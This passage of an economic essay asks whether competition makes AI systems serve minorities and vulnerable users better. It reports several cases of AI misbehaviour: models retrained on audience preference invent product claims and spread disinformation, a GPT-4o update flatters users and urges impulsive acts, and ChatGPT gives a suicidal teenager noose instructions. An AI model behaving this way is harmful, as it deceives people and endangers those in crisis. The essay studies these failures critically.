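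Switching services helps people with severe dysarthria much less, because even the best service gets half of their words wrong. They are also the most likely to need voice control, since many have trouble using a keyboard. A written instruction to transcribe the English exactly lowered GPT-4o's error rate for severe cases from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped producing text in other languages. Changing to the best service would have lowered the error rate by about as much.

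*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 open speech-recognition models on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter. Measured against what the speakers meant to say, error rates ranged from 14% to 73%. Someone dictating a letter wants a transcript of the intended words, but a speech therapist wants every repetition included. The best model for dictation, NVIDIA's Canary, was not the best for therapy. Most rankings are published with no indication of which of the two they measure, so a buyer who follows one can choose the wrong product.

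Written dialect causes similar problems. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six models judge whether posts in African American English were positive or negative. Depending on the model, the judgment changed for 13% to 48% of posts when the same content appeared in standard English. A company that sorts customer complaints with the worst of these models will more often misread some customers, who didn't choose the model.

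*DialectLLM* (2026) tested 17 models on dialect tasks such as telling Nigerian from Philippine English, and scores ranged from about 0.33 for the small open-weight Qwen3 8B to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.1. A model that recognises a dialect may not use it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at spotting the dialect's features when it reasoned first, but then used them least when it continued a conversation. This may not be a failure, since some speakers would find it insulting for a chatbot to imitate them.

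### Have the gaps narrowed as rivals multiplied?

In 2020 Stanford researchers tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites their finding that the average error rate was 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed sound, not from differences in grammar.

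Many more companies now sell speech recognition, and it is far more accurate. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine models from three generations on the same varied recordings. The oldest got 32% of words wrong, the middle generation 8% to 12%, and the best of the newest under 5%. The relative gap between ethnic groups narrowed much less. The error rate for the worst-served group was 3.1 to 4.0 times that of the best-served group with OpenAI's Whisper models, and 2.3 times with the fairest of the newest models.

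The ratio is similar for accents. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly for voices with a standard American accent and 88.1% for voices with a Mandarin accent. A second closed system scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Both systems made 1.9 times as many mistakes with the Mandarin accent as with the American one. A speaker with a Mandarin accent would gain 1.7 percentage points by switching to the better system, but would still get fewer correct answers than a speaker with a standard American accent using the worse one.

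A system can improve for a disadvantaged group even if the ratio of error rates stays the same. If error rates fall from 20% for that group and 10% for everyone else to 4% and 2%, the group still has twice the error rate, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2 and its members can now use the product. People in small groups have gained a lot from general improvements that weren't aimed at them.

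It is harder to tell whether competition produced any of this. Better training methods and more computing would help every company and every group at once, which is roughly what the speech results show. If companies were competing for small groups, we would also expect the ratio to shrink and weaker companies to copy whichever one served a group best.

The tokenizers offer a partial test. OpenAI doubled the length of its fragment list for GPT-4o in 2024, and the penalty for Hindi fell by two thirds. Meta's Llama 4 cut the Amharic penalty to 3.1 in April 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 four months later with the same tokenizer, and Amharic text still took 7.4 times as many tokens as English. The longer list didn't help Santali or N'Ko on OpenAI's models, and both improved only where a company's tokenizer covered the script. OpenAI may have had other reasons to keep its tokenizer, since replacing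 one means retraining the model, but a rival's lead in Amharic evidently wasn't enough to make OpenAI replace it.

None of these studies compares markets with different numbers of providers, as Waldfogel did for radio. A useful test would track languages that gained another serious provider at different dates and check whether the existing providers then improved faster in those languages.

### What happened after Gender Shades

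Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as men or women. The audit used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each company's error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

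The companies were already competing, but competition had not exposed or closed these accuracy gaps. Their customers were software developers, who saw only one overall accuracy figure. The women whose faces the software misclassified were not customers, so they could not switch to a competitor.

Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test a few months later and added two companies that the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM, but it was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. Amazon and Kairos sold the same service in the same market and could have read the same news, but their error rates were about as high as those of the named companies in the first audit.

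There is no earlier figure for Amazon or Kairos, so they might have been improving too. The comparison is still the best evidence in this field that publicity achieved something competition had not. Publicity gave developers, journalists and legislators a number they could compare, and it made the named companies accountable for how their systems treated people who weren't paying them.

Public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors measure. *Saving Face* (2020) tested face-analysis products on several tasks and found that Amazon's and Microsoft's had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing gender, the task on which both companies had already faced public audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits the audit with leading to fairer AI systems, which is true of the audited task but much less certain for other tasks.

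Publicity also doesn't always work. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, the five companies in the 2020 speech audit have never disclosed the racial gap, even after the audit.

### When every rival fails the same people

Having several providers helps most when their systems fail different people. If one assistant can't understand a man's voice, another may. In a *monoculture*, rival systems make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data or share components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the theory to the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. In 2021, they showed that each firm can gain by adopting the same accurate scoring system, even though the firms' combined choices become worse than if they had used separate, less accurate judgements.

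*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a measure of shared failure, which divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three speech services each misunderstand 20% of a group's requests and their failures are independent, all three will fail on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of requests, and a user who tries all three will nearly always be understood. If all three in fact fail on 8%, the measure is 10, and the second and third services help much less than they would if failures were independent.

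Language models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, users may therefore encounter fewer errors but find the remaining ones harder to avoid by switching providers.

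Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any measure of excess overlap between AI systems' errors needs an assumption about what independent systems would do, and that the result changes with the models and questions chosen. For example, every service will fail on a recording too noisy for anyone to understand, so that shared failure isn't evidence about their training data. A researcher who allows for hard recordings will find less monoculture than one who doesn't.

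Competing systems share the same weaknesses in some small languages but not in others. Ten of the 11 tokenizers Somide tested needed between 8.6 and 8.9 times as many tokens for N'Ko as for English, and no model can do much in Ekpeye. All the companies depend on the web for text, and the web has little in either language. In languages with somewhat more text, such as Odia, the providers differ enough that users can get better results by switching. Monoculture seems to be worst for the smallest groups, who already have the fewest alternatives.

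### Specialists and community models

Companies that set out to serve a neglected group sometimes outperform much larger ones. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested speech recognition on English spoken with more than 100 African accents. On a large set of read sentences, OpenAI's service got 24.7% of words wrong, Microsoft's 28.4%, Amazon's 32.8% and Google's Chirp 35.0%. Sahara V2, from the start-up Intron, got 11.8% wrong. On sentences full of African names, numbers and spoken commands, Intron's error rate was 11.7%, while the lowest among the big companies was 35.7%.

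All the researchers work for Intron, which also created several of the test sets, so they had a strong incentive to choose tests that suited its product. However, they published most of the recordings and reported that on longer conversations between two people, Intron only tied with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 12.0%, and a free model from NVIDIA did slightly better.

People with African accents are a minority of OpenAI's users but Intron's whole market. There are many of them, and hospitals and banks will pay for systems that understand them. A company serving Ekpeye speakers would have far fewer customers.

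A company can start serving a small language cheaply by adapting a free model, but it inherits the original model's weaknesses in that language. Sarvam built Sarvam-M by adapting an open-weight model from the French firm Mistral and kept Mistral's tokenizer, so a Santali sentence still needed 12.5 times as many tokens as an English one. That ratio fell to 1.8 only with Sarvam's later 30B and 105B models, which use a new tokenizer.

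AI providers that specialize in certain languages also neglect some users. Sarvam's earlier model, Sarvam-1, was very efficient for Hindi and Marathi but needed about seven times as many tokens for Urdu, Sindhi and Kashmiri in Arabic script as for English. It was also the least efficient of the nine tokenizers on Hindi typed in Latin letters, which is how many Indians write messages. Serval's French tokenizer needed 30% to 38% more tokens for Spanish and German than Mistral's did.

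Commercial funding covered only part of this work. Intron and Sarvam have both raised venture capital, but the Indian government also chose Sarvam in 2025 to build a national language model and gave it access to subsidised computing. New Zealand's government gave the Māori broadcaster a science grant for its speech work. *Global PIQA* relied on 350 researchers who worked unpaid in return for being named as co-authors.

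Big companies also pay for some of it by giving models away. A start-up in Addis Ababa can run Google's Gemma 4 on its own machines and use about a third as many tokens for Amharic as it would with GPT-5. The quality is lower, though. Its 31-billion-parameter version was the best open-weight model in *Global PIQA*, but averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African ones.

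## Does competition supply safeguards that few customers ask for?

An Amharic speaker can try two chatbots in an afternoon and keep the one that writes better Amharic. Safeguards such as crisis support are harder to sell than language quality, because few customers compare them and many find them mildly annoying.

### Whose wishes set the quality

In a 1975 paper, Spence explained why a monopolist can get quality wrong even when it knows its customers well. A company that charges everybody the same price judges an improvement by what it is worth to its marginal customers. If they would pay $1 more for it, the company can raise its price by $1 without losing anyone. Another customer may value the improvement at $100, but she also pays only $1 more, so the company earns nothing from the other $99.

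Let N be the number of customers and C′(s) the cost of adding a little more of a safeguard s. Let vₘ be what that little more is worth to the marginal customer, and v̄ what it is worth to the average one. The company stops adding when

N × vₘ = C′(s),

but the best level for its customers as a whole is where

N × v̄ = C′(s).

A company that designs safeguards to win over customers who are undecided about subscribing may provide more or less protection than its average customer wants. For example, if nervous parents are the ones hesitating, it may build stricter parental controls than the average customer would choose.

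Crisis support can be worth more than it costs even when most subscribers would rather not have it. Suppose a chatbot company with 10 million subscribers could add it for $2 million a year. It would be worth $100 a year to 2% of them, or 200,000 people, while the other 9.8 million would each pay $1 a year to avoid it. The net benefit is $20 million minus $9.8 million, or $10.2 million, which is about five times the cost. Per subscriber, that is a benefit of $1.02 for a cost of 20 cents.

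Now suppose the 200,000 depend on the chatbot and would stay with or without the safeguard. The marginal customers then all come from the other group, so vₘ is −$1. To keep them, the company has to cut everybody's price by $1, which costs $10 million on top of the $2 million for the safeguard. The company would lose $12 million a year by adding the safeguard, even though the net benefit to customers exceeds the safeguard's cost by $8.2 million.

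To correct the level of a safeguard that the market supplies, a regulator would need to know the average value customers place on it, and Spence pointed out that prices don't reveal this. Asking customers doesn't reveal it either, because people who will need a safeguard such as crisis support often don't know yet that they will.

A company that has built a good digital product can make a worse version at no extra cost by switching parts off. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models a monopolist that pays once to build its best version and sells reduced versions at lower prices. The ideal quality again depends on the average customer's valuation, and the monopolist again builds a lower quality than the ideal. With the functions used in the paper's graphs, it builds about 65% of the ideal quality and gives a reduced version to the 19% of customers who value quality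 least.

In this economic model, any quality that a second firm can match becomes free under competition, so fewer customers are left with a reduced version, but the best version gets worse. A blind student on a free plan gains if a company has already built what she needs, but loses if none has. The model assumes that everyone likes quality, so it fits features such as image descriptions much better than safeguards that annoy people.

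### When a rival can win with a safeguard

Suppose two companies, A and B, split 10 million subscribers equally and charge the same fixed price. Each subscriber brings in $50 a year beyond the cost of serving them. Each company has 100,000 subscribers who need crisis support and 4.9 million who don't. If only A adds the safeguard, it attracts some of B's subscribers who need crisis support and loses some of its own who don't. The table shows the change in A's yearly profit after the safeguard's $2 million cost.

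| Share of B's vulnerable users who switch to A | None of A's other users leave | 0.5% of them leave | 2% of them leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +$3.0 million | +$1.8 million | −$1.9 million |
| 50% | +$0.5 million | −$0.7 million | −$4.4 million |
| 10% | −$1.5 million | −$2.7 million | −$6.4 million |

There are 49 other users for every vulnerable one, so losing 1% of the other users cancels the gain from attracting 49% of B's vulnerable users.

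A monopolist that charged the same fixed price would lose $2 million a year in every cell, provided its customers would rather put up with the nuisance than go without a chatbot. Competition makes the safeguard profitable if it is popular. If it is unpopular, a company that wants to protect these people out of conscience might pay more than three times as much with one rival as it would with none.

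The figures in the table also apply, with the signs reversed, to a company thinking of dropping a safeguard that both companies already have. In the bottom right-hand case, the first company to drop it gains $6.4 million a year.

In the top left-hand case, A's gain won't last. B has lost 100,000 customers worth $5 million a year and can win them back by spending $2 million a year, so it will copy the safeguard. Both companies then have their old customers, and each is $2 million a year worse off than if neither had added the safeguard. Neither can drop it alone without losing its vulnerable users, so those users stay protected. But a company that expects its rival to copy quickly may never add the safeguard in the first place.

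A company can avoid inconveniencing customers who don't want a safeguard by making it optional, as parental controls are. This works when someone turns it on in advance, which a person in a crisis probably won't have done.

This analysis assumes that vulnerable users know which company has the safeguard. If only one in ten knows, the bottom row applies, and the safeguard loses money even if nobody minds it. The analysis also assumes that the person the safeguard protects is a customer. If a chatbot user harasses someone else, the victim's loss appears in neither vₘ nor v̄, so even a company that followed its customers' average wishes would ignore it.

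### Fixing security flaws

Software security is a useful comparison because nearly every customer wants it but very few can judge it. When someone reports a flaw that hackers could use, the maker has to write a *patch*, code that fixes the flaw, and researchers can measure how long that takes.

The same security flaw often appears in several companies' products. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared patching times by how many direct rivals and how many companies in other markets shared a flaw. More competition was associated with faster patches, and the number of companies in other markets also mattered.

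Fear of losing customers can't fully explain the second finding, because a company can't lose customers to a firm that sells something else. A more likely explanation is that each patch draws attention to the flaw, so hackers and customers learn which companies haven't fixed it yet. Something similar might happen if one trick made several chatbots drop their crisis responses and one company announced a fix.

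Arrah-Marie Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She studied 586 web browser flaws that the browsers' makers patched between 2007 and 2016. Browsers are free, and their makers earn money from users' searches, so they compete on quality. With one fewer competitor, a maker released its patch about five days sooner. The effect was weaker for a browser with a very large market share.

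Her model gives a reason. If n browsers share the users in proportion to their security, each one's spending on security settles at a level proportional to

√((1 − B)(n − 1)/n²),

where B is the share of users who never switch. With no such users, the level is 0 for a monopolist, 0.50 for each of two rivals, 0.47 for each of three and 0.30 for each of ten. The monopolist spends nothing because everybody needs a browser and would use its product anyway. With many rivals, each has only a small share to defend, and a little extra security wins few users. If half of the users never switch, every figure falls by about 30%.

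The evidence for the model is weaker than the formula makes it look. Microsoft's Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 flaws, so the results mostly describe one company. The number of competing browsers varies only over time, and although Jo allowed for a general trend, other changes in the same years could account for part of the five days. The data contain no monopoly, so Jo couldn't use them to test the model's prediction that a monopolist would spend nothing.

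### Free products and paid ones

The way a company earns its money also matters. de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, describe two firms whose customers can lose money or private data to hackers. The number of successful attacks on a firm is

h(1 − σ)²n,

where n is its share of customers, σ the share of its flaws that it has fixed and h what a hacker gains per customer. The square is there because fixing flaws both stops attacks and discourages hackers from trying. Raising σ from 50% to 75% therefore cuts successful attacks by three quarters.

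If the firms charge for their products, they spend too little on security, sometimes less than a monopolist would. Hackers prefer large targets, so a firm that wins customers by cutting its price also becomes more attractive to hackers, which puts some customers off. This makes price cuts less rewarding and keeps prices high. Better security would remove this deterrent and lead to more price cutting, so neither firm wants much of it.

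When products are free and funded by advertising, firms can't compete on price, so security becomes a way to win users. Firms may then spend more on security than a monopolist would, and even more than it is worth. But security attracts only users who can observe it, so a firm has little to gain from competing on it when almost no users can.

This would matter a good deal to someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year and whose conversations hackers could publish. Under this model, a free assistant funded by advertising might guard those conversations better than one that charges $20 a month, as long as enough users take security into account. The model covers theft by outsiders but not an advertising company's own use of what people tell its chatbot, where the company earns more by protecting them less.

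De Cornière and Taylor also work out how large a fine for a breach should be. When firms charge customers, the best fine is larger than the customers' losses. When firms earn their money from advertising, the best fine is no larger than those losses, because competition already gives firms a reason to protect people. A single level of fine for free and paid chatbots would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

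### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars, and licensed private garages do most of them at a price the state sets. Most of these garages also do repairs, and a loyal customer can bring in thousands of dollars a year. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust aren't the garage's customers.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages. They compared pass rates by the number of other testing garages within 0.2 miles, after allowing for the neighbourhood, the year, and the car's mileage, make, model and age. The average pass rate was 93%, and each extra garage nearby raised it by about 0.09 percentage points.

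| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each extra garage nearby, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All cars | +0.09 |
| Cars built from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars built from 2001 | about 0 |
| At established garages | +0.07 |
| At new garages | +0.29 |
| Ordinary makes | +0.11 |
| Luxury makes | about 0 |

Nearby rivals raised pass rates only for older cars, which is good evidence of cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allow a test with two incomplete checks on cars built up to 2000 but only one on later cars, so the trick is much easier with older cars. Nearby rivals had no such effect at garages that test only their own company's or city's vehicles, since those garages have no customers to lose.

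The results for luxury cars fit Spence's argument closely. Garages bent the rules for customers who might leave, but having rivals nearby didn't make them more lenient with luxury-car owners, who were less likely than other drivers to go elsewhere.

With no rivals nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones, with a pass rate almost one point lower. But they responded so strongly to competition that with five or more rivals they were more lenient than established garages. 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year. Because the state fixes the price, newcomers can't attract drivers with a discount, and some apparently offered an easy pass instead. A small AI company trying to take users from ChatGPT with a less restrictive chatbot would be in much the same position.

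Each rival has a small effect. Seven cars in every hundred fail, so 0.09 points is slightly more than one in every hundred failing cars. Earlier studies that Bennett and colleagues cite estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. The number of nearby rivals can explain only some of that, and much of the rest presumably comes from letting drivers choose a garage at all.

### Why the studies disagree

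Other research on misconduct is also mixed. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, carmakers facing fiercer competition cheated more on emissions. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar cars available to buyers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes research that found companies under competitive pressure committed less misconduct, spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies caught misbehaving did worse afterwards only if they had competitors.

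The table of profits for companies A and B accounts for most of the disagreement. A security patch annoys hardly anyone, so a company that patches quickly loses no customers and may win a few. A strict emissions test annoys every driver who fails, and the people it protects from pollution can't take their business elsewhere. Customers who learn of a scandal can leave, but only if there is a rival to switch to.

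The number of companies therefore explains less than whether customers can see a protection, want it and are the people it protects. Customers have difficulty seeing crisis support in a chatbot, and often don't want it. But it is more likely than an emissions test to protect the customer, because the person in crisis is a user, while an emissions test mainly protects other people.

Removing competition doesn't solve the problem. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust, and the air got dirtier. They limited the tanks because bigger ones take up boot space that buyers want.

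### Models trained to win an audience

AI companies can retrain their products on what users prefer, so market pressure can change a chatbot's behaviour without anyone deciding to weaken a safeguard. *Moloch's Bargain* imitates this with two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with about eight billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

1. A model wrote two versions of a message, which was a sales pitch for an electronics product on Amazon, a statement for a congressional candidate or a social media post about a news story. Its instructions told it to be truthful.
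2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini from different character descriptions, read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and picked one.
3. The researchers retrained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the readers had thought.
4. They set the retrained model against its original self on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and had GPT-4o check the messages for deception and other harms.

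With the second method, the models won more often by an average of 3.2 percentage points in sales, 4.0 in elections and 5.0 on social media (a 50% win rate would be a draw). Harmful output also rose in most cases. The researchers then repeated the whole experiment with a different simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table averages the results across both models and both training methods.

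| Harmful output | Change with the first audience | Change with the second audience |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |

The models' advantage over their original versions was larger with the second audience, at 7.4 points in sales, 6.0 in elections and 5.8 on social media. They won more often, yet on three of the five measures their harmful output barely rose or fell. This weakens the title's suggestion that success has to come with more harm. Only misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric rose clearly with both audiences.

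The percentages also make some small changes look large. Qwen made misleading claims in about 9 of its 1,024 sales pitches before training with the second method and 13 afterwards, a rise of 40%. The increase in its social media posts containing disinformation, from about 17 to 49, is more serious. Llama's disinformation posts fell from about 80 to 57.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated checks. The abstract's election figures also combine one model's gain with the other's harms.

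One of the sales pitches shows how the harm arises. The original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. The retrained model called the case soft, flexible silicone, which the product description didn't say. The simulated shoppers couldn't check, so an invented detail could only help the pitch. Real shoppers can return the case, though people also preferred the retrained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

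The rise in populist rhetoric, which occurred with both audiences, is the result that matters most for minorities. The researchers count this rhetoric as a harm partly because it can portray minority groups as corrupt or illegitimate. The people it targets are mostly not the voters whose approval the model was learning to win.

None of this evidence compares a competitive market with a monopoly. A monopolist could also train its model to please customers and might get the same result. The experiment isolates the effect of rewarding whatever an audience picks, and competition strengthens that reward only if customers would have stayed with a monopolist. The experiment also provides little evidence about crisis support. The nearest measure, encouragement of unsafe behaviour, rose with one audience and fell slightly with the other, and GPT-4o missed four of the ten cases that human checkers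 had flagged.

The company that supplies a model can also block this kind of training. When the researchers tried to retrain GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, it automatically rejected the election task. The service had no comparable block on the sales or social media tasks.

### Do users want safer AI?

The profits in the table depend on how many ordinary users a safeguard drives away, which varies by safeguard. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people disliked extra flattery, so a company can probably limit it without losing many users, and competition should help to keep it down. Content filters frustrated the users Awan and colleagues surveyed, so they probably drive more users away, and competition should tend to weaken them.

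Neither finding covers the 2%. Even the ordinary chatbot in the flattery experiment tended to agree with people, and agreement that pleases someone choosing between two investments could endanger someone who has decided to stop taking his medication. A company that sets flattery to the level most users prefer would give him too much, and its average satisfaction score would not show the problem.

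Asking people what they would pay for a safer chatbot addresses only one of Spence's two questions. If a representative sample would pay $2 a month on average, that is an estimate of v̄, which helps a regulator decide whether the safeguard is worth having. But a company's choice depends on the people who would actually change provider, so the average doesn't predict it. A *choice experiment*, in which people pick between products that differ in price and several features, comes closer to predicting that choice. Even then, respondents aren't spending their own money, and somebody who is well on the day of the survey may put a low value on help that he will badly need later.

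Some buyers choose on behalf of people who wouldn't ask for safeguards themselves. A school district that signs up 50,000 pupils can send the same distressed messages to three chatbots and compare the replies before it pays for one. Crisis support can then decide which provider wins the contract, even though hardly any of the pupils would have switched chatbots to get it. An adult who uses a free chatbot on their own has no buyer making that comparison for them.

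## Has rivalry weakened or strengthened AI companies' safeguards?

Most people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis had already chosen it for other reasons, so their safety depends on what its maker chose to build. Lawsuits, bankruptcy filings and interviews with staff have made some of the makers' choices public. Rivals influenced a few of these choices, but judges, regulators and daily usage figures seem to have influenced more of them.

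### One user in 670

In autumn 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at more than 1.35 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's reported 900 million users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, by the company's figures, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people at the time.

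Ordinary testing can easily miss problems that affect such a small share of users. A company that tried a new version on 1,000 random users for a week would expect one or two of them to have a suicidal conversation. If ChatGPT replied well to 99% of the 1.35 million users who have such conversations each week, 13,500 would still get a bad reply.

OpenAI made these estimates itself, and the first counts only explicit signs. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the danger, since perhaps 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, because the 5% to 15% covers everyone who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI's figure covers people who showed symptoms in a sample of chats.

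Protection also costs less per person at a larger company. If a crisis programme costs $2 million a year, OpenAI would pay about $1.50 for each person who has a conversation showing distress on ChatGPT in a typical week. A rival with a million users and the same rate of distress would have 1,500 such people and pay about $1,330 for each.

ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line in their country, and OpenAI says it works with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. In 2026 the company began giving the model short summaries of safety-related context. In its own tests, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, and that users had no meaningful preference between the old and new replies in everyday chats. If users are equally indifferent outside the tests, a company could add this safeguard and lose almost no users to rivals.

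### The flattering update

The best-documented case of a company weakening a safeguard is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. By then OpenAI's product managers were tracking how often people returned each day or week. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested them on some users. One version, known internally as HH, did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily.

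The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH, a new version of the model, flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that it praised everything, including a proposal for a soggy cereal café, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

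Engineers traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to replies users had liked. *Moloch's Bargain* imitated this process with simulated audiences. OpenAI had no test for flattery ready, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. Customers can't see a company's internal tests, so OpenAI was unlikely to lose business by not having this one.

OpenAI replaced HH with the previous version, from March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that it was also too flattering, but the company wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It stayed in use until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Complaints from vocal users therefore led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery within days, but a milder form remained for more than three months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine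 went to hospital and three died.

Those figures can't show how many people would have become ill anyway, but the individual conversations are disturbing. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for tying a noose before he killed himself in April. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could get worse during long conversations.

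The evidence that rivalry drove OpenAI's decisions is much stronger for October than for the April release. The known reason for the April release is that HH brought people back more often, which a monopolist with investors to satisfy would also want. GPT-5 later flattered people less and pushed back against delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that users weren't connecting with the safer chatbot. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

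In the same month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could now choose a personality, and he promised adults erotic conversations. The rivalry and the loosening of restrictions occurred within the same few weeks, but nobody has shown that one caused the other, and OpenAI kept its crisis measures. An October test by Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates products for children, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

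The daily-use target suits vulnerable people poorly, whatever the reason for it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people for a month and found that those with the worst mental and social outcomes used ChatGPT the most on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so heavy use may not have caused the harm. But OpenAI's main measure of success still went up when these people came back.

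### The staff who read disturbing chats

During the months when ChatGPT was flattering users, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, because the law requires it, child exploitation material. The company only later began searching for signs of suicide or psychosis, and it can now alert parents whose children indicate that they plan to harm themselves.

People still have to read some of what the software finds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. If reviewers spent five minutes a week on each of the 1.35 million people, OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time reviewers. At $20 an hour, they would cost $117 million a year, about 1.4% of the $8.4 billion a year that subscribers were paying as of mid-2025. OpenAI can afford that, but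 many users would object to strangers reading their most private conversations, which is another reason to review fewer of them.

A case in Canada shows how hard it is to decide whether to report a user to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders overruled them because the conversations didn't meet their threshold for reporting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI closed the account, and the user opened another. In February 2026 she killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Altman later apologised to the town.

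OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers the victims' legal claims, which the company can still contest. Even if the claims are true, a monopolist would also have an image to protect, and no public evidence links the decision not to call the police to a competitor. The injured children had no say as customers. Competition could conceivably have made things worse, since some users would move to a chatbot that never calls the police.

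### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI let people create and talk to chatbots that played celebrities, game characters, friends and lovers. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Other families also sued, and the company settled several cases in 2026.

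On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November, and it limited their time until then. *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) and *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) both attribute the ban to lawsuits and political pressure. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company anyway in January. No one has reported that Character.AI was losing families to a safer competitor. The threat of legal action produced one of the strictest protections for minors that any chatbot company had adopted.

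Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The figures below come from his court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
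|---|---|
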